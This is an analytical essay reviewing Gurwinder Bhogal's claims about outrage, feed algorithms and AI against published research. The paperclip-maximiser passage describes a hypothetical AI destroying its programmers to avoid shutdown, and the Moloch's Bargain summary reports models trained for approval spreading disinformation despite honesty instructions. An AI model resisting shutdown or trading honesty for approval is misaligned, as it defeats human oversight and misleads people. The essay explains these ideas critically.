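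This is good support for the modest version of Bhogal's loop. The effect is small, and it was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, so it probably doesn't compound indefinitely. It could matter more for someone with a large following, whose feedback can far more than double. But the software measured only what people wrote, so the results don't show whether they had become angrier or had just learned to sound angry.

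Brady and colleagues also found that people copy those around them. Users in ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics. The British Psychological Society's *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future* points out that people in moderate networks were more sensitive to likes and shares. This fits Bhogal's picture of moderates drifting towards the fringe better than his idea of the "purity spiral", because likes should matter a lot to members of extreme groups if they are competing for each other's approval.

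Molly Crockett, the senior author, blamed the amplification of outrage on a business model that optimises for engagement. The data can't establish that, because the researchers didn't compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, where people would still collect likes.

### Switching the algorithm off

Andrew Guess and colleagues made that comparison with Meta's cooperation in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). They studied more than 20,000 Facebook users and more than 20,000 Instagram users for three months around the 2020 US election, and randomly assigned some users on each platform a chronological feed. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Their dislike of people on the other political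 side, known as affective polarisation, didn't measurably change.

If ranking were a major cause of political hatred, three months without it should probably have made some difference. But Facebook had adopted emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the algorithm in the comparison may have been less harmful than usual.

A later experiment on X suggests another reason for caution. In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned about 5,000 American users to either the For You feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) reports that people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and became more conservative on some questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. People who switched the other way didn't become less conservative.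 The researchers think this is because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off.

So an experiment that only switches an algorithm off, as the 2020 one did, can miss effects the algorithm has already had. This supports Bhogal's view that feeds shape people's opinions. But his claims about tribalism depend on a change in affective polarisation, and Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in either direction.

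### Changing what the algorithm shows

The strongest evidence for those claims comes from *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024). *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. In a summary by Stanford University (2025), the researchers call chronological ranking a blunt instrument because it changes everything in the feed at once, while they wanted to move only the hostile posts.

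Piccardi and colleagues ran their experiment without X's help by asking 1,256 American X users to install a browser extension that reordered their For You feeds as the pages loaded. Experiments on a platform usually require the company's cooperation, which it rarely gives, as Joshua Tucker and Jenny Allen explain in CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025). A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. Before the experiment began, about a tenth of the posts people saw were hostile by this measure.

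The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the first three were a baseline. For the remaining week, one experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed and another added more of them. Each experiment had its own control group. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100.

| Effect relative to the control group | Hostile posts pushed down (727 people) | Hostile posts added (529 people) |
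|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Feelings moved in the expected direction in both experiments and among both Democrats and Republicans. Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

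Piccardi and colleagues equate the two-degree shift to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the shift was meaningful by the standards of polarisation research. Still, two points out of 100 is a small change for any one person, and the three-year comparison partly reflects how slowly the national average moves. The margins of error on the after-study figures also extend almost to zero, and the effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey. Nobody can tell from a one-week study whether the effects of hostile posts would add up over years or whether people would get used to them.

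Another result fits poorly with Bhogal's account. If feeds promote hostility because it is engaging, hostile posts should get more engagement than milder ones. Political posts did get more engagement than non-political posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Showing hostile posts lower in the feed also had no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted things. Piccardi and colleagues still suspect that X amplifies hostile posts, because it favours political content in general. But on this evidence, a platform could show people much less hostility with little loss of engagement.

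### Without a recommendation algorithm

Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg, at the University of Amsterdam, tested whether the same problems would appear on a platform with no such algorithm. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), they built a simulated network of AI agents with political profiles modelled on real Americans. The agents could post, repost and follow each other. Widely reposted posts were more likely to reach strangers, but no software predicted what each agent would engage with.

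The agents sorted themselves into partisan clusters anyway. A small elite got most of the attention, and more partisan voices got more of it than moderate ones. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six reforms, most of which helped only a little. A purely chronological feed spread attention more evenly but increased the advantage of extreme voices.

They explain this with a loop much like Bhogal's. Agents repost what provokes them, reposts bring the author new followers, and those followers see more of the same. If real people behave this way, Bhogal is right that audiences reward extremity and that readers should watch what they click on, but replacing the algorithm wouldn't fix much. However, the agents were language models, which learn partly from text that people wrote on social media, so they may have been imitating users whom ranked feeds had already shaped.

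## What Bhogal expects from AI

Bhogal first uses AI as a metaphor in his writing on feeds. In his TikTok essays he compares Western capitalism to an artificial intelligence that has escaped human control, a comparison he takes from Nick Land. His remarks on actual AI systems came later and are much shorter, and most are in a letter from March 2025 and a few entries in a list from December 2025.

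### Capitalism as a runaway AI

In his 1995 essay "Meltdown", Land described markets and technology speeding each other up until society loses control of both. Bhogal explains this with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. A business programs an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and the AI starts turning everything on Earth into paperclips. When its programmers try to switch it off, it turns them into paperclips too, because it can't make any once it is off. It does this without being programmed to hate people or to want to survive, because its goal leaves out everything else people care about and almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody can shut you down.

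In Bhogal's reading of Land, the market turns everything into commodities, much as a paperclip-making AI would turn everything into paperclips. This includes criticism of the market, since critics also publish for profit. Land concluded that nobody can oppose this process and that the only way to change it is to push it further, a position called accelerationism.

Bhogal explains short videos the same way. Under capitalism people work for pleasures but don't want to wait for them, so businesses compete to shorten the delay between desire and reward. Over a century, popular entertainment went from cinema to television, then to YouTube videos lasting minutes and TikTok clips lasting seconds. He thinks TikTok has almost eliminated the delay.

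The comparison works best for a single company's ranking formula, which is optimized for a narrow goal and doesn't account for other harms. Facebook put such a goal ahead of what its users had said they wanted when it weakened its "bad for the world" model.

The comparison is much weaker for a whole economy. The paperclip maximiser is one agent with one fixed goal, and it plans far enough ahead to stop anyone interfering. A market has millions of buyers and sellers who want different things and follow no common plan. Governments can also shut parts of it down. India banned TikTok in 2020, and the company had no way to resist. Demand continued, and Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts largely took TikTok's place there, as Bhogal would expect.

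Tastes don't all move in one direction either, since the market that produced TikTok also produced very long podcasts. A July 2024 interview with Bhogal on the show Modern Wisdom lasted 108 minutes, according to ivy.fm's *Podcasts about gurwinder*.

Bhogal's remedy is to make apps like TikTok as unfashionable as cigarettes, which can work only if the comparison does not hold here. If people can lose their taste for these apps, companies that follow demand will have to change what they sell, and Land is wrong that criticism only strengthens the system.

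Bhogal also mentions that many Chinese democracy advocates see the Communist Party as the runaway AI. They call Xi Jinping the "Accelerator-in-Chief", and some activists flood official tip-off lines with reports of minor or invented offences, hoping the party will break down trying to enforce all its petty rules. If the comparison to a runaway AI fits a one-party state as well as it fits American capitalism, it is probably more about large systems that are hard to correct than about markets.

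Land, like Wang Huning, saw stronger authority as the cure, and came to favour rule by elites who don't answer to the public. Bhogal would rather not exchange "the soft tyranny of dopamine for the hard tyranny of despots". He accepts that nobody controls a democracy's direction, but he thinks control by one bad leader is worse. He cites the one-child policy, which he blames for China's population crisis. In the 2023 version he also cites the damage the zero-covid policy did to the economy. He says attempts by a "Great Leader" to impose meaning on everyone have a long record of failure.

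That is a good argument against dictatorship, but it leaves out the more ordinary option, regulation. A democracy can restrict how companies design feeds without telling anyone what to value.

### Slop

Bhogal wrote about AI-made content in *26 Useful Concepts for 2026* and its UnHerd counterpart, *How to navigate the Year of Slop*. Slop is low-quality content produced in bulk, now mostly with AI. The internet-culture writer Ryan Broderick, quoted by Willison (2024), defined it more narrowly as content that feels worthless, feels forced on the viewer by a company or an algorithm, and feels optimised to be that way. By this definition people can make slop without AI, and Broderick's example was Taylor Swift's stream of alternate versions of her songs.

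Scientific American points out that not everything made with AI is slop. The main change is that slop now costs almost nothing to produce, while it takes up everyone else's attention and makes them doubt what they see.

Bhogal expects AI to damage public argument. He thinks that when propaganda is unlimited, whoever produces the most slop will beat whoever has the best arguments. He also thinks people will stop looking for the truth once finding it takes more effort than it is worth, and will settle for whichever falsehood "stinks least".

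As evidence of the flood, he says that AI now writes more online articles than humans do. This matches a 2025 analysis by the search-marketing firm Graphite, which found that AI-written articles overtook human-written ones in November 2024 and then levelled off at about half. But Graphite counted published articles, which are a poor guide to what people read. It also found that humans had written 86% of the articles ranking in Google's search results.

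Feeds may be worse than search. The New World's *Everyday philosophy* cites a Guardian report that up to a fifth of the videos YouTube shows to new users are low-grade filler made to attract views. That figure applies to accounts with no viewing history, so regular users could see more or less filler, depending on what they watch.

Bhogal also says that language models competing for votes or likes will push lies and "ragebait", even when told to be honest. He appears to be referring to *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), in which Batu El and James Zou of Stanford trained small models to win over simulated audiences. In the simulations, a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more.

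This looks a lot like audience capture, with a model in place of the creator. Bhogal asks, "is the AI misaligned, or are we?" An AI is misaligned when it pursues something other than what people intended. His question assumes that people reward lies, which this experiment can't show because the audiences were also language models. The experiment does show that training a model to win approval can make it less honest, regardless of its instructions.

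### Persuasion and quantity

Bhogal wrote in December 2025 that research was increasingly finding AI more persuasive than people. Later evidence supports this. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

His prediction that the most slop will win has held up less well. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) report an experiment with 3,160 people. For some of them, a chatbot covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

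Eight weeks of a chatbot dropping hints changed minds no more than one conversation did, which suggests that quantity isn't what matters. The comparison isn't a perfect test, since economic policy may not come up often in someone's chats, and one chatbot dropping hints is different from thousands of accounts repeating the same claim. But it suggests that people change their minds when they pay attention to an argument, and slop mostly gets little attention. The bigger risk may be a machine that can make a good argument in a million conversations at once, at least to people willing to talk to it.

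Neither experiment tests Bhogal's other worry, that people will give up on finding the truth. That could happen if slop made checking too tiresome, even if it persuaded no one. This worry seems the more plausible of the two, although people could also respond by relying more on sources they already trust. Bhogal seems to be counting on that response. He promises to write everything he publishes himself, and plans video chats in which paying subscribers can ask him to justify any sentence on his blog.

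### Handing over thought

Bhogal's fullest statement on AI is in *Avoiding the Automation of your Heart* (2025), an exchange of letters with Freya India, a British writer on young women and technology. India worries that people who ask ChatGPT to check their messages or settle their arguments will gradually stop trusting their own judgement. Bhogal shares the concern, and considers people giving up thinking a greater danger than machines learning to think.

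Bhogal doesn't think this will happen to everyone. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates feared that writing would ruin people's memories. Bhogal says that writing did make people dependent on it, but helped them far more than it harmed them. He thinks AI could either help or harm people, depending on how much agency they already have, meaning roughly how much they take charge of their own lives and choices.

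Bhogal gives the example of someone who uses a chatbot to write flirtatious messages. A low-agency person sends the first line it produces, while a high-agency person asks for several, compares them and learns what works. Bhogal calls AI a "personality amplifier" because it increases the agency of people who already have it and reduces that of people who have little. He expects the gap to compound, and uses H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* to illustrate where it might lead. In the novel, the idle Eloi have grown too feeble-minded to notice that the Morlocks, who maintain their machines, are farming them for meat.

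He attributes the temptation to a dislike of thinking, which uses time and energy that were scarce when humans evolved. He cites a 2014 experiment in which people left alone in a room with nothing to do but think began giving themselves electric shocks. The experiment is weaker support than it sounds, because the published figures cover 42 people who had earlier said they would pay to avoid another shock, and 24 of them never pressed the button. Being bored in an empty room also isn't much like having a problem to solve.

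The first part of his argument, that people think less when a machine can do it for them, has reasonable support. Cognitive offloading, or handing a mental task to a tool, is much older than AI. Lauren Richmond, a psychologist at Stony Brook University, told New Scientist that once people have offloaded something, such as a grocery list, they "almost kind of mentally delete it". In *Your brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or unaided. The unaided writers showed the strongest connectivity between brain regions. In *Almost Every Thing No One Told You About AI*, aaleeinwonderland recounts that the chatbot group had weaker connectivity, struggled to quote their own essays and had little sense of having written them.

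Refractor's *Are Chatbots Eroding Our Thinking Abilities?* describes this research as preliminary, and headlines about it overstated the results. People whose brains do less work during a task haven't necessarily lost the ability to do it. As with phones, testing for lasting harm means taking the tool away and seeing how people perform.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes in a Turkish high school, with nearly a thousand students in total, to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot set up as a tutor, or only their books and notes. The tutor withheld the answers and gave hints that teachers had helped design. All the students then took an exam without AI.

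| Compared with books and notes | Practice, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutor chatbot | 127% better | no significant difference |

Students used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch, as Bhogal fears, and learned less than they would have without it. The tutor version, built on the same model, avoided this harm. Students' personalities can't explain the difference, because the researchers assigned the classes at random.

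AI can also improve learning. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues at Harvard had 194 physics students learn one topic in class and another at home from an AI tutor built on established teaching methods. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, and in less time. The researchers tested them immediately afterwards, so the study doesn't show how much they remembered later.

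Some evidence also supports the amplifier idea. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot secretly rigged to be right on some and wrong on others. Compared with people working alone, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. People who enjoyed thinking less, or who scored lower on a test of abstract reasoning, were more likely to accept its wrong answers. This fits Bhogal's view that people differ in how they use AI, but it doesn't show that the differences grow over time, as they would have to for the Eloi forecast to come true.

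People started going to gyms after machines made physical effort optional, and Bhogal thinks they now need a mental equivalent. He recommends writing, especially keeping a journal. He suggests asking what you learned today, what you regret, and where you would be in ten years if you repeated today every day. He also suggests asking what you would do with ten times more agency. In the December list he adds that you should then do it, a tip that appears as "Cammarata's Razor" in Recomendo's *26 Useful Concepts for 2026*.

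This is good advice, and the essay experiment gives some evidence that writing unaided takes more mental effort. But it doesn't fit well with the flirting example, where the high-agency user also skips the writing and only chooses between drafts. It also makes the user do all the work, and awareness may not be enough. Day, Jackson, Cascio and others warn in *The Essays*, a 2026 collection of expert opinion, that even people who know the danger tend to give in. The Turkish experiment suggests that designers could do much of the work instead. Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research argued for this in a 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought*, in which he imagined AI that helps people think better as well as get the job done.

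### Handing over feeling

In his December list, Bhogal extends his worry about AI from thinking to companionship. He writes that a third of British adults use chatbots for emotional support, and asks whether AI will leave people more isolated by numbing their loneliness. The figure seems to come from a survey by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and counts anyone who had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. Only about 4% did so daily. That is still a lot of people, but most users were probably not replacing their friends with AI.

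Bhogal poses the isolation claim as a question, and the research hasn't settled it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Cathy Fang and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and socialised less. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but let people decide how long to use the chatbot, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more.

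### More capable systems

Bhogal says little about how AI will develop. In the December list he argues that people overestimate a new technology's short-term effects and underestimate its long-term ones, so AI could be both a bubble and the most transformative technology since fire. The claim is reasonable but very hard to disprove, since either a crash or a boom would fit it. He also expects language models to worsen the flood of weak and fraudulent academic papers, which he blames on the pressure to publish.

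His most specific forecast is that agency will determine who succeeds. For most of history, he says, intelligence limited what people could accomplish, but now that machines can supply it, the limit will be how actively people use it. He wrote this in March 2025, when most people used chatbots one question at a time. AI agents can now plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, so people can hand over some of the initiative too.

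In these texts, Bhogal doesn't say how to align AI with human intentions, whether people could lose control of it, or how governments should regulate it. He uses the paperclip maximiser to explain capitalism, and his line about misalignment is a quip about audiences. In a 2024 conversation with the philosopher Peter Boghossian, listed by ivy.fm, he discussed political bias in language models and how hard it is to test and correct. In the December list, he warns against giving a government any power you wouldn't want your enemies to have, but he doesn't apply this to AI.

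The same list includes an entry on prophecies of doom, which also doesn't mention AI. Bhogal argues that such predictions usually fail because they treat future generations as passive, when people notice problems and solve them. He cites the Malthusian trap (the prediction that population would outgrow the food supply), the ozone layer and the Y2K computer bug. This argument is hard to reconcile with his warning that TikTok could wreck a generation, or with his reference to the Eloi. People also took the warnings about the ozone layer and Y2K seriously and acted on them, largely through regulation in the case of the ozone layer.
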